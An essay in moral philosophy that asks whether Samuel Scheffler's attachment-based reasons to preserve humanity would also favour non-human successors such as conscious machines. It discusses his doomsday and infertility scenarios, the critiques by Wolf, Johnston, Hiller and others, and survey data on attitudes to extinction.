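# Whether our reasons to preserve humanity extend to non-human successors

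## Valuing, attachment and the kinds of successor

Philosophers working on the ethics of human extinction, a young branch of moral philosophy, ask whether the end of humanity would be bad, and why. Some of this work concerns successors, beings that live on after humans and take over some part of our place. They might descend from us, be built by us, or have no connection to us. Many people want humanity to continue long after their own deaths, but it is less clear whether their reasons for wanting this are also reasons to welcome a non-human successor.

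Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, describes a case in which people either upload their minds to machines or develop artificial intelligence that becomes conscious, and in time no humans remain. The machines reason, have emotions and a culture, and go on making scientific discoveries. They may well live longer than we do and have more time for games. If machines like these outlived humanity, would what we care about have survived?

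Someone who thinks our reasons to preserve humanity extend to machine successors presumably values thinking, art and happiness regardless of whose they are. Someone who hesitates has to say what is missing, which is awkward because we are assuming that the machines can do everything we can. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler's account of why people care about the future may explain the hesitation. He thinks they care mainly because they are already attached to one another, to projects and traditions, and to humanity itself.

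### Valuing a thing and thinking it valuable

In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) distinguishes valuing something from believing that it is valuable. Valuing includes that belief, but a person who values a thing is also liable to a range of emotions about it, depending on how it fares, and feels that the thing merits those emotions. She also treats facts about it as reasons when she decides what to do. Many people believe that a thing is valuable without responding to it in any of these ways.

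Scheffler's usual example is friendship. If I value my friendship with you, I will feel distress when you come to harm and see reasons to act on your behalf that I do not have toward other people, even though they are worth no less than you. He also imagines an antique rug that has belonged to one family for generations. Its owner can admit that other antique rugs are just as fine, and she may even have some reason to help preserve them. But she has further reasons to look after her own rug, which strangers do not share and which do not apply to their rugs.

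The rug example shows why our reasons to preserve humanity might not extend to a successor, however good it is. A dealer who offers the owner a better rug has not given her what she wanted. Similarly, a person could believe that the machines' music and science would be valuable, perhaps more valuable than ours, and still not value them as she values ours.

Scheffler, in *One Life to Lead* (2025), bases his conception of leading a human life on attachments of this sort. Thomas Nagel, reviewing the book in the *London Review of Books* in 2026, quotes him as calling valuing "a selective or contrastive notion". We can recognise the value of any number of things, but we can be emotionally invested in only some of them. Scheffler concludes that special concern for one's friends is not a bias, because it is part of valuing a friendship. That seems right about friends, but it doesn't settle whether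 a preference for human successors resembles loyalty to a friend or prejudice against outsiders.

### How attachment reaches the future

At first sight, this account makes concern for the future harder to explain. Scheffler argues that valuing involves attachment, and that attachment requires a kind of acquaintance we cannot have with things that have never existed. So I cannot value the friends I have yet to make, or the children I have yet to conceive, in the way I value the ones I have. Nor can anyone value an unwritten novel as readers value *Middlemarch*. We do value our plans and hopes before they are fulfilled, but the plans and hopes themselves already exist. In *Meaning and Value Across the Generations*, Scheffler grants that we cannot, in any straightforward sense, form personal relationships with people who will live long after our deaths, but he insists that they still matter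 greatly to us.

Scheffler's solution relies on our valuing things that exist now. The Berkeley lectures describe "something approaching a conceptual connection" between valuing a thing and wanting it to last. This is the conservative disposition, the tendency to preserve the particular things one values, even where something of equal or greater value could replace them. It has nothing to do with conservative politics, and he develops it partly from an essay by the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Many things people value, such as a language, a science or a way of celebrating weddings, consist of human activity and outlast any one participant. Wanting such a thing to last means wanting people to carry it on after one is dead. People may also be attached to humanity itself. The disposition therefore supports a wish for new generations, even though it applies directly only to what exists or has existed.

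Scheffler's *Why worry about future generations?* (2018) divides the resulting reasons into four kinds (love, interest, valuation and reciprocity) and holds that none of them depends on beneficence. He also conjectures that people would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities if they knew humanity would soon end. By "we" he means himself and anyone who shares his attitudes, so a reader who feels no attachment to humanity is not a counterexample. There may be fewer such readers than they themselves think. *On the Love for Humanity and Future Generations* (2025) defends a qualified version of the claim that we love humanity, citing our reactions to a series of possible futures.

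The disposition gives us reasons that other reasons can outweigh, and it leaves room for making new things. Scheffler points out that humans are always developing new ways of living, so preserving humanity means preserving a process of invention that nobody can predict. This raises the question of whether a new kind of being would be one more human invention or would bring that process to an end.

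A critic may complain that a preference for existing things is mere status quo bias. Scheffler replies that he cannot see what the alternative would be, or what it would mean to be as attached to the friends one will someday have as to the friends one has now. I think this reply works as far as it goes, but future humans do not exist yet either, so the requirement of acquaintance gives them no advantage over future machines. If attachment favours human successors, it must be because they would carry on things we are already attached to, and other beings could not do so, or not as well.

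### The beneficence view

The main rival account begins with beneficence, concern for the welfare of others, here of all future beings. On this view future lives matter by how good they are, whoever lives them. Its defenders usually rely on an axiology, a theory of which outcomes are better than which. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, sets out the best-known candidate, the Total View: one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more value in total. If value consists of welfare, and w₁, w₂ and so on stand for the welfare of everyone who ever lives, then the value of an outcome is simply

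V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ.

The sum does not depend on what kind of being each w belongs to, so V would stay the same if every future human were replaced by a machine whose life went equally well.

In practice, total wellbeing may even be higher with digital successors. Torres reports a calculation by Carl Sagan on which 500 trillion more people could live on Earth over the next ten million years. Longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, arrive at 10⁵⁸ or more, over forty orders of magnitude higher, by assuming that civilization spreads through space and runs digital people on enormous computers. Both figures are speculative, and they matter only if the lives are good. But someone who holds the Total View and accepts such figures has reason to hope for digital successors as well as to tolerate them.

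One can care about welfare without accepting any of this. Torres holds, with some qualifications, that extinction would be bad only insofar as it caused suffering or cut lives short. If so, the harm would be the same whether or not humanity had successors.

Scheffler doubts that totals of good and bad explain our concern for humanity's survival. He thinks that if people learned the Earth would soon end, few would subtract the lost joy and friendship from the torture and genocide that would also cease. He admits that nobody can verify this conjecture. He also mentions two possible replies. People may jump to the conclusion that the losses are greater, or they may think human existence so valuable that any outcome with it is better than every outcome without it. He finds neither reply very plausible, though he does not argue against them.

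Hilary Greaves, a philosopher who defends longtermism, raised a more troubling objection in a review of Scheffler's 2018 book. She complained that Scheffler mostly describes what people do care about, whereas the beneficence view explains why they should. She suspected that people love humanity and its works largely because they recognise that future generations matter. If she is right, attachment may add little to the question of successors, and we ought to care as much about a machine whose life mattered as much as a human life. Scheffler would deny that reasons of attachment derive from impartial value. The rug example supports him, since the owner's special reasons do not come from any special quality of the rug.

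The two kinds of reason can conflict. In *A good exit*, Handfield argues that the most important reasons to prolong our species are partial ones, which will arise from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects that impartial reasons will sooner or later favour hastening its end. Scheffler allows beneficence a role, so on his view too a person could have reasons of attachment to keep humanity going and reasons of beneficence to let something else take over.

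### Four things "humanity" can mean

An attachment to humanity extends to a successor only if the successor continues what the person is attached to. People use the word "humanity" for at least four things, so it can be unclear what that is.

The simplest sense of "humanity" is the biological species, *Homo sapiens*. In this sense, humanity ends when the last human dies. Finneron-Burns describes cases in which many of us would say that humanity has ended even though the species survives. In one, a catastrophe leaves perhaps a single man and woman, who can feed themselves but cannot rebuild the population. In another, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason, and with it art, science and complex language.

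Humanity can also mean a line of descent from parents to children, whatever species the later generations belong to. If humans slowly evolved into something else, our species would end but the line would continue. Some writers use a much broader notion of descent. As Torres notes, Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" for any descendants of ours with comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to establish existential risk as a subject, defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Torres draws the odd consequence that humanity, on Bostrom's definition, would still exist if a superintelligent machine killed every one of us. Two people who both want to avoid human extinction may therefore disagree widely about what should survive.

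In a third sense, humanity is a community of persons, beings who can reason, respond to moral considerations and live in relationships with one another. Toby Ord, another writer on existential risk, comes close to this sense when he counts any new moral agents we give rise to as part of humanity. The machines in the opening case would qualify if they are what they seem.

Lastly, we can think of humanity as the bearer of a history and of cultures. Johann Frick, who argues that humanity has final value (value for its own sake), imagines successive human generations that each start from scratch, with no knowledge that any earlier one existed. The species survives, and its members may be persons in every sense, but Frick thinks that much of what we mean by humanity is gone. R. Jay Wallace, in a reply to Scheffler, says that we love humanity in an "enriched" sense, meaning a species that has historically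 sustained a complex set of cultural and personal meanings. History is a large part of this definition, but it is still the history of a species, so a machine that had merely stored our libraries would not obviously fit.

Finneron-Burns prefers a combined definition, on which humanity consists of human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. To explain why bodies matter, she borrows Bernard Williams's idea that it can matter to us that humans do the thinking and composing, because we feel kinship with our own kind, even if it might make no difference from the point of view of the cosmos. This is very close to an attachment-based reason, which people have because of what they already value. She then concludes that a future of intelligent life without humans would be no better than extinction, but this does not follow from her definition. Even if intelligent machines are not humanity,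 a mathematician might be glad that they were still proving theorems, precisely because of her attachment to mathematics.

### Kinds of extinction and of successor

The word "extinction" needs similar care. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, distinguishes three kinds. Terminal extinction occurs when *Homo sapiens* disappears forever, whatever comes afterwards. Final extinction occurs when the species disappears forever and leaves no successors. Normative extinction occurs when there are successors but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. The article is a polemic against ideas about the future that Torres attributes to technology leaders, but one can use the distinctions without taking a side in that dispute.

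The labels are used inconsistently. In a comment on Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, Torres uses "terminal extinction" for the case in which we leave no successors, which Torres calls "final extinction" in the 2023 article. It is clearer to say "extinction without successors" for what the article calls final extinction, and "extinction with successors" for what it calls terminal extinction that is not also final. Normative extinction is then extinction with successors who fall short in some respect. People disagree about what successors ought to have, so it is best to name the respect each time. Torres gives the example of an artificial intelligence that kills everyone and devotes itself to making paperclips, and counts it as a successor because it comes after us. Many writers would consider its arrival an existential catastrophe, a permanent loss of most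 of what humanity's future could have been, and no better than an empty Earth.

Successors differ in what they continue. The table supposes that no humans remain, except in the second row.

| What comes after us | The species | The line of descent | A community of persons | Our history and cultures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ends | Ends | Ends | End |
| Later human generations | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continue if each generation learns from the last |
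| Descendants who gradually cease to be human | Ends | Continues | Continues if they remain persons | Depends on what they keep |
| Machines that people make to follow them | Ends | Disputable, since making is not begetting | Depends on what the machines are like | Depends on what people pass on |
| Beings that displace us | Ends | Depends on their origin | Depends on what they are like | Depends on what they take up |

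Uploads are hard to place in the table. Bostrom describes a successful upload as preserving the original mind's memories, skills, values and consciousness, in which case some of the machines might be us. Beings we had no part in creating, such as a species that evolves here long after we are gone, could form a community of persons and might discover our history.

The table also leaves out how the change comes about. People might make machines as a kind of offspring when humans could have continued, or make the same machines because no human could be saved. Machines might also push aside humans who wanted to stay. The machines could have identical capacities and libraries in all three cases, and advocates may claim in any of them that the machines would be better than us. Similarly, the owner of the rug might feel differently about a replacement if the old one had burned in a fire than if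 the dealer had burned it to make the sale.

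## No successors: the doomsday and infertility scenarios

Scheffler describes two scenarios, doomsday and infertility, in which humanity ends and nothing takes our place. He asks how people would live if they knew this was going to happen. Their reactions may show what they want from the future, and therefore what a successor would have to provide.

### The doomsday scenario

Scheffler asks you to imagine that you will live to a normal age, but that a giant asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. He then asks how knowing this would affect the rest of your life. He admits that he doesn't say how you learned of the collision or whether anyone else knows, and that nobody can check your answer.

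Scheffler is confident that few people would be indifferent to the doomsday collision, although it would neither shorten their lives nor hurt them. So people care about things they will never experience. Someone might object that they would experience dread beforehand, but Scheffler replies that they would not dread the collision unless it already mattered to them.

It would also affect their work. Scheffler thinks cancer researchers, for example, might well lose much of their motivation, because a cure may be many years away and even one found tomorrow would have little time to help anyone. Much of medicine, engineering and political activism is vulnerable for the same reasons.

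The researcher's loss of motivation may seem banal, because nobody pursues a goal she knows she cannot reach. Scheffler agrees, but he finds it remarkable that she stays motivated even if she expects to die before the cure arrives, whereas the deaths of everyone else would weaken or destroy her motivation.

Scheffler does not claim to know whether historians and theoretical physicists would carry on with their work. A historian's work usually has no practical benefit that the asteroid would prevent, and its readers would still be alive for a while. Scheffler is more confident about child-rearing. Any child would die no later than thirty days after its parent, so he doubts that people would be as keen to have children or take on the demands of raising them. People seem most likely to keep seeking comfort and pleasure, though he wonders what they would find comforting under such conditions.

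The collision would also end every tradition. Scheffler defines traditions as practices whose organising purpose is to preserve what people value beyond the life of any one person or generation. Someone who helps keep up a liturgy or a craft can see herself as its custodian for later generations, which gives her what he calls a personalized relation to the future. She can picture a world in which she would still have been at home, so dying is more like leaving a party early. If no one will take over from her, she may see less point in her contribution.

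### Why Scheffler needs the infertile world

The doomsday scenario does not isolate concern for humanity very well. The asteroid would kill any of your children still alive thirty days after your death, which would horrify you even if the rest of humanity survived. Your horror at the scenario might therefore reflect only your love for your children.

Scheffler removes this complication with the plot of P. D. James's 1992 novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has had a baby for more than twenty-five years and the last generation is growing old. The infertility does not shorten anyone's life. You also can't grieve for the particular people who will never exist, since there are no such people. If you would still find this world terrible, your reason cannot simply be fear for your family.

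James imagines mounting apathy, more suicides, and a government that opens pornography shops to keep up interest in sex. Her protagonist, an Oxford don, finds books, music and wine rarely give him pleasure any more. Scheffler thinks this could well happen. We regard reading a novel or eating an excellent meal as part of a good human life, and he suggests that we tacitly think of a human life as one in a chain of generations. If so, we cannot assume that novels and meals would be as rewarding for people who knew the chain was about to end.

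Scheffler knows that a novel is weak evidence for any of this. *Valuing the “Afterlife”* (Hiller 2023) adds that James's characters also have selfish worries. They hoard goods because no younger people will look after them, and the hoarding helps to wreck their society. In Cuarón's film, the factions keep fighting after a baby is born.

People in the infertile world might also be reacting to more particular losses. Languages, religions and nations would all die out, and a Welsh speaker might mourn Welsh more than humanity. Scheffler grants that people would feel such losses, but he believes the end of humanity as such would also affect them.

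Both scenarios leave the Earth without persons of any kind, so our reactions to them don't show whether we would miss human beings or persons in general. In a footnote, Scheffler imagines that a new species of non-human persons suddenly appears as humans die out. He thinks this might console us somewhat, depending on what the newcomers were like and how their history was related to ours. But he doubts we would find it as good as our own survival, partly because he doubts the newcomers would give us a personalized relation to the future. He also rejects the idea that we only want our values to survive, in which case non-human persons who shared them might do just as well as humans. His reason is that we want humans to continue even though we know their values will change, sometimes in ways we would not welcome.

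### The afterlife conjecture

Scheffler calls the continued life of others after one's own death the "collective afterlife". His "afterlife conjecture" is that people who knew humanity would soon end would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, stop seeing reasons to pursue them, and become emotionally detached from them. He does not claim to have proved this, but he finds it plausible, hopes that his audience will too, and assumes it is true so that he can ask what follows.

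The conjecture covers many activities, but not all. People in severe pain would still want relief. Friendship would probably still matter, though friends usually share outside interests, and they might lose those interests. Within a game of Monopoly, a hotel would be as important as before, though Scheffler is unsure whether anyone would still enjoy playing. The collective afterlife would also still matter, since its absence is what would upset everyone.

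As it stands, the conjecture is about psychology. To show that people also hold a view about value, Scheffler imagines that an all-powerful being offers to either restore the infertile world's collective afterlife or give people a drug that makes them falsely believe in one. He expects people to regard the drug as a poor substitute. If so, they think, perhaps mistakenly, that the value of their activities depends on there actually being a collective afterlife, whatever they believe.

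Samuel Scheffler published his lectures on these scenarios in 2013 as *Death and the Afterlife*, with commentaries by Susan Wolf and three other philosophers. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Wolf accepts that the news that humanity was about to end would disorient people at first, but sees no good reason why they should not in time "snap out of it". They could still create beauty, gain wisdom and help each other.

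Scheffler's lectures already contain a partial answer to Wolf. He allows that we might be mistaken to lose heart, but he finds this hard to believe about cancer research or efforts to keep a community going. He is less certain about intellectual work. If a historian gave up his research on Bulgarian military history, we could say that he had made a mistake, or that he had discovered how much the value of the research depended on its place in a continuing human history. Wolf's view is easier to accept for the historian than for the cancer researcher, because he can still find out what happened and tell his colleagues, while she can no longer do most of what she set out to do.

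### Do strangers matter more to us than our own survival?

From the conjecture, Scheffler moves to a bolder claim, which he admits is surprising. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Everyone now alive will die before very long. We know this, and it does not make most of us doubt that our activities are worthwhile.
2. In the infertile world, everyone now alive also dies, and no sooner than they otherwise would. The only difference is that no new people come into existence.
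3. In the infertile world, people would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities. This is the afterlife conjecture.
4. So, in some respects, the existence of people we will never know matters more to us than our own survival and the survival of the people we love.

Scheffler says "in some respects" because he means that our ability to find things worthwhile depends more on humanity's survival than on our own. He does not mean that we generally put posterity's interests ahead of ours.

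One could object that people in the infertile world are simply in shock, because they grew up expecting humanity to continue, whereas we grow up expecting to die. Scheffler agrees that a change in expectations can be devastating, and that people who had thought themselves immortal would take the news of their mortality badly. But he suspects that even children raised as the last generation would never become confident in the value of what they did.

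People in the infertile world might also dread a lonely and uncomfortable old age. Scheffler answers that they would find their situation catastrophic even if machines could guarantee their comfort.

Wolf and Harry Frankfurt objected to Scheffler's claim that these reactions reveal the limits of our egoism. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2014), a review of the book in Boston Review, the philosopher Mark Johnston explains their objection. If the end of humanity would ruin my life by making it purposeless, I have a selfish reason to hope that it does not happen. Scheffler replied that the word "egoism" matters little, and that it would still be remarkable if our peace of mind depended so heavily on strangers. That seems fair, but Johnston adds that a few more generations might be enough to protect our peace of mind, in which case concern for the more distant future would have to come from benevolence.

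Frankfurt also suggested that we want the species to continue largely because natural selection gave us the desire. In the lectures, Scheffler comments on a similar idea, that evolution explains why people want their descendants to outlive them. He says that an evolutionary explanation of parental love would not show that the love isn't real. The same could be said of love for humanity, though such an explanation does not show that the love is justified either.

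### Is the comparison fair?

Johnston's more serious objection to the fourth step is that our lives depend on the Big Bang, yet it would be absurd to conclude that the Big Bang matters more to us than our friends do. Scheffler anticipated a similar objection. He imagines that a mineral deficiency makes people lose confidence in their pursuits, and he denies that the mineral would then matter more to them than their own survival. He says humanity's survival is different because we care about it for its own sake, and because its imminent end would strike us as a reason why other things mattered less. This distinguishes humanity's survival from the mineral, but it does not show that we care about humanity more than about our friends.

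Johnston thinks we could find out only by imagining both losses equally vividly. Suppose that everyone you care about is in a prison that a bomb will destroy in an hour. If you save them, they will live normal lives, but a doomsday device will wipe out humanity after they have all died. This comparison is still not quite fair, because the strangers vastly outnumber your friends, so a little benevolence towards each stranger could decide the matter. Johnston therefore imagines that you have ties to an infertile tribe that makes up half of humanity, and that the other half will survive for only several more generations if the tribe dies. He says he does not know what he would choose.

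Hiller argues that the inference in Scheffler's comparison is fallacious, however vividly we imagine the cases. Let P mean that people now alive live on indefinitely, and let F mean that new generations continue indefinitely. Suppose that the value we place on each outcome is as follows:

V(P and F) = 11,000  
V(F without P) = 10,000  
V(neither) = 100

Losing P lowers the total by only 1,000, and losing F afterwards lowers it by another 9,900. The larger drop doesn't show that F is more important, because P is already gone by the time we lose F. Hiller compares a trekker who crosses a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. She does best with all the fruit, gets by with either kind alone, and dies with neither. If she loses the apples first, losing the oranges is a catastrophe. This doesn't make oranges better than apples, because losing the apples would have been just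 as catastrophic if she had lost the oranges first.

A fair comparison requires a fourth value, V(P without F), which we cannot learn from Scheffler's two scenarios. If it were 10,500, we would rather live on indefinitely with the people we love than die and make way for new generations. Hiller suspects many people would choose this, though he admits he is guessing and recommends asking them.

Hiller considers the reply that none of us can live indefinitely, so we should ask only what we value given that we will die. He thinks this misses the point, because Scheffler claims to have found a deep feature of what we value, and a preference for the living may be deeper still. Hiller is right about the bolder claim. But a trekker who has lost her apples depends on her oranges, even if she always preferred apples. Mortal people might likewise depend on future generations without caring about them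 more than about their own children.

Scheffler offers one comparison that avoids this difficulty. You can either die sooner and have humanity survive for a long time, or live longer as the only human on Earth. He would choose the earlier death without hesitation, but he admits that this is mainly because a life without other people would seem worthless to him. Niko Kolodny, who edited the book, suggested a variant in which you live to a ripe old age and humanity perishes when you do. If you would still give up some years to prevent that, you are not just avoiding solitude. But you may be saving your children, who would otherwise die when you did. A better variant would have your long life make everyone infertile instead, so that your choice could not cause anyone else to die early.

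### Wanting humanity to continue for other reasons

Scheffler takes our reactions as evidence that we care about more than experiences and more than the best overall result, that we want to preserve the particular things we value, and that we want a personalized relation to the future. Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, imagines people with none of these characteristics and argues that they would have reasons as strong as ours to want humanity to continue.

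Someone who thinks only experiences have value could be distressed by what the last generation would go through. Someone who cares only about consequences could want traditions to survive because they produce good results. Cholbi also doubts that valuing a thing involves wanting to preserve it, since people can value childhood without wanting to remain children. He finds it more plausible that wanting to preserve a thing requires valuing it.

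In discussing the personalized relation to the future, Cholbi borrows the philosopher Galen Strawson's description of "Episodics", people who have little sense that their present self existed in the distant past or will exist in the distant future. They have no life story for later generations to complete, but they can still hope that humanity lasts, because more time allows more value to exist.

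The appeal to the last generation's suffering is not very convincing. There will be a last generation whenever humanity ends, so its suffering is a reason to prefer a later end only if a later last generation would suffer less. The appeal to greater total value is better, though Cholbi accepts that it depends on how well future people would live.

Scheffler can accept that other people have other reasons, and Cholbi notes that Scheffler claims only that our reactions suggest or support his picture of our values. But those reactions are weaker evidence if someone with very different values would react similarly. That person and someone with the values Scheffler describes would both regret an empty Earth, though they might disagree about machines taking our place, because value could continue to exist without humans. So people's dismay in the infertile world does not show whether they should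 welcome a non-human successor.

### The Ponzi objection

Humanity will end eventually, so one might wonder why we are not demoralised already. In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, the nine-year-old Alvy Singer stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. Scheffler thinks we need humanity to last only for a healthy, indefinitely long period after our deaths. He speculates that we do not know how to fit billions of years into our thinking about what matters.

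Johnston argues that Scheffler's view leads back to Alvy's. If future humans spent their time in gang wars across the galaxy, or as docile food for aliens, Johnston would be at least as demoralised as if there were no humans at all. So if the value of our lives depends on future people, it must depend on their lives being full of value too. The last generation has no successors, so on this view their lives lack value. The generation before them has only those lives to look forward to, so its lives lack value as well. Repeating the step takes us back to the first humans, and we have to conclude that nobody has ever had a life of value. Johnston compares this to a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money and collapses when there are no new investors.

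He concludes that we depend on the future less than Scheffler thinks. Eating, conversation, music and raising children bring a joy that does not depend on later generations to validate it. He suggests that even in the last days, gratitude for all the good that human lives had contained might sustain people.

Kauppinen (2014), in *Flourishing and Finitude*, replies that Johnston gives up too much. Living for the pleasures of the present seems to him shallow, even a little desperate, when so much of what we do is directed at the future. He proposes that many activities have less point without a realistic prospect of making a positive difference to later generations. Those generations need only be able to benefit from what we do, appreciate it, or carry it on, even if they do not flourish.

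The difference also has to fall within what Kauppinen calls the activity's meaning horizon, the number of generations after which further ones would add nothing to the activity's point. If cancer research is as worthwhile with 100 generations of beneficiaries as with 101, humanity ending after the hundredth would not make it less worthwhile. Kauppinen points out that the horizon alone would not stop the regress, because the last generation would still fall within the horizon of the one before.

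The regress stops because a generation can help people who do not flourish. The second-to-last generation can cure the diseases of the last and teach them its songs, so its research and traditions keep some of their point. Earlier generations do better, and those far enough back lose nothing. Only the last generation has no one to work for, and Kauppinen accepts that it cannot flourish as we can at our best. Johnston would probably find this too gloomy, but it is much less gloomy than concluding that nobody ever flourished.

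Kauppinen describes a "Reset Event" to show that bare survival is not enough. A catastrophe wipes out every trace of human activity and kills everyone except a few babies, whom friendly animals raise. Their descendants develop their own science and art and may flourish, but they inherit nothing from us except their genes. Kauppinen thinks this prospect would demoralise us about as much as doomsday would.

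If he is right, whether our successors continue what we started may matter more than whether they are human. Machines that continued our mathematics might meet his condition better than the babies' descendants would, though the machines would have no use for a cure for cancer.

### What people say about extinction

Scheffler's conjecture is about how people would react, so one might hope to test it. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 2,507 people about extinction. Of the 183 Americans in a preliminary study, 78 per cent said that extinction would be bad.

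The main experiments slightly adapted a comparison devised by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater, that between the first and second outcomes or that between the second and third. People who chose the difference between the second and third count as finding extinction "uniquely bad". Parfit thought this was the right answer and that most people would disagree.

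The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions of the question. They ran all five versions with 1,251 British and 855 American participants, and two of them with 196 Oxford students. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

| Version | What participants considered | British | American | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
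| Control | A catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of people | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Animals | A catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of zebras | 44% | 35% | Not run |
| Sterilisation | 80% or 100% of people become unable to have children | 47% | 29% | Not run |
| Salience | The control, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | Not run |
| Utopia | The control, with a very long and much better future if humanity survives | 77% | 67% | 77% |

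Parfit's prediction was correct. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and suffering, and think little about the long term unless prompted.

The sterilisation version comes closest to the infertile world, because nobody dies. Twice as many British participants found extinction uniquely bad in this version as in the control. The increase among Americans was smaller and just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Most participants in both countries still thought that going from no sterilisation to 80 per cent was worse than going from 80 to 100 per cent. This is a problem for Scheffler if he expects people to be struck above all by the end of humanity as such. But he also says that we take the collective afterlife for granted and rarely notice how much it matters to us, which fits the effect of the reminder.

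Participants in the utopia group read about the prospect of happier lives and judged extinction worse, but they had also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture forever. Some may have been responding to that loss, which would matter to anyone attached to those things, so the result may not favour beneficence.

The American and student experiments were replications within the same project. More recently, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, repeated the simpler question of whether extinction would be bad with two American samples, of 185 and 251 people, and 143 people in China. In each sample, between 66 and 70 per cent said that extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, between 6 and 9 per cent said it would be good, and the rest said neither. The reasons participants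 endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, our duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. When the larger American sample ranked eight social issues, reducing the risk of extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

We can't tell from these answers whether people would lose interest in their work if they knew that humanity was about to end. A participant who thinks the first 80 per cent of deaths matter most could still despair in the infertile world, and one who calls extinction terrible might go on with her research. Scheffler also restricts his claims to people who do not believe in life after death, and samples of the general public presumably include many who do. The "we" in his claims may well cover a majority of people if the claim is only that extinction is bad. But between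 a fifth and a little over a quarter of the participants in the recent surveys called it neither good nor bad, and fewer than a quarter of the British and American participants in the control groups found it uniquely bad.

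## Human successors: Scheffler's four reasons

People who dread the infertile world may dread several losses at once, and a successor might make up for some but not others. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Scheffler distinguishes these losses by giving four kinds of reason to care about those who come after us: interest, love, valuation and reciprocity. He has in mind ordinary human successors, born to human parents and raised among other humans. Knowing what people want from them helps us ask whether non-human successors could provide it.

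### The chain of generations

Scheffler thinks we see future people as generations, each producing the next "in the familiar way", rather than as a crowd who happen to live later than we do. He applies the same idea to humanity's survival in a passage that Crocker (2021) quotes and disputes in *Is It Future Generations That Are Important?* According to Scheffler, we want the chain of generations to continue, so that for a good long time there are people related in familiar ways to those before and after them, and not just for human beings to exist at some time in the future.

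Suppose humanity dies out and, ten thousand years later, a machine grows a few thousand healthy babies from frozen embryos. Human beings would exist again, but no human would have raised them or taught them anything. This would not meet Scheffler's condition for the survival we hope for, even if these people lived well.

Scheffler attaches no importance to the survival of his own family line, and he thinks it "reductionist" to see our successors only in terms of biological descent. The familiar ways of producing successors presumably include raising children as well as having them. Crocker agrees about family lines, and would be about as interested in the people of the distant future if none were his descendants. But he argues that Scheffler still ties our concern too tightly to human generations.

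In one of Crocker's cases, scientists clone humans from Egyptian mummies, or from the bones of very early *Homo sapiens*. The clones' connection to us is wholly unfamiliar, but Crocker sees no reason why we should not love them as members of our species. In another case, aliens kidnap the residents of Kathmandu or Calgary and raise their children in ignorance of everything on Earth. Their line could continue for many generations. Crocker thinks we would want to help these descendants, and might love them, but would have none of Scheffler's other reasons to care about them, because they would not share our projects or our view of the world.

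Crocker also returns to P. D. James's infertile world, at the point when the youngest people are in their seventies. Aliens crash-land there, expecting never to see their own kind again, and eagerly absorb human culture. They argue with the remaining humans about whether Hamlet was really mad, and one helps a man called Bob add to his collection of beer-bottle caps. The humans might still regret that their species was dying out, but Crocker thinks they would regret it less than if their culture were dying too.

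The kidnapping case does not count against Scheffler, because the aliens break one of the familiar links between generations when they cut children off from everything their parents knew. The crash-landing case is harder for him, because our culture continues but the chain of human generations does not. But Scheffler allows that non-human newcomers might console us somewhat, so he and Crocker may disagree only about how much consolation they would offer. The amount could well depend on which of the four reasons one has in mind.

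### Reasons of interest

Scheffler uses the phrase "value-laden life" for a life of wholehearted engagement in a range of activities that one finds valuable. His argument from interest goes roughly like this:

1. Each of us has an interest in leading a value-laden life.
2. The value of many of our activities depends on humanity surviving long after we are gone.
3. So each of us has an interest in humanity surviving long after we are gone.

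The second step restates the afterlife conjecture as a claim about value. *Motivating future-oriented actions* (Westerink 2020), a master's thesis on Scheffler's work, lists four features that make an activity's value vulnerable to humanity's end. Two of them, pursuing distant goals and handing on a heritage, already appeared in the doomsday scenario. The third is allowing people to be part of something larger than themselves, which Scheffler finds in science, politics, religion and even organised sport. The fourth is helping people imagine what human societies might become, as history and literature do. Scheffler thinks that some of these activities would lose all their value if humanity were about to end, and that others would lose only part of it.

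One of Scheffler's examples is the average philosopher, who does not want to be "a solipsistic scribbler labouring at a private diary". Greaves explains in her review of the book, *Scheffler, Samuel. Why Worry About Future Generations?*, that many people get far more satisfaction from shared projects that they know are important to others. The philosopher needs readers who will take up her arguments, but the example doesn't require them to be human. For an engineer's work on making bridges safer in earthquakes to have a point, however, her successors must cross bridges and be capable of being hurt by falling off them.

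### Reasons of love

Scheffler believes that people also care about humanity for its own sake, a concern he calls love of humanity. *Samuel Scheffler, Why Worry About Future Generations?* (Meijers and Wolters, 2020) sets out his evidence. The end of humanity would shock and sadden us, and not only because it would cut our projects short. Many people also devote their lives to work whose greatest benefits may come after they die, which would be odd if they did not care about the people who will benefit.

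Scheffler quotes with approval the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who had a "strong, personal, unprincipled preference" for human life to continue. Bennett thought it would be a great shame if "this great biological and spiritual adventure" ended. In the passage, which Crocker reproduces, Bennett adds that he wants there to be animals descended from members of his own species, rather than animals that fit some general biological or psychological description. Intelligent creatures that evolved from octopuses would not have satisfied him, nor would machines. But he did not say that our descendants had to remain human, so he might have welcomed a new species that we evolved into.

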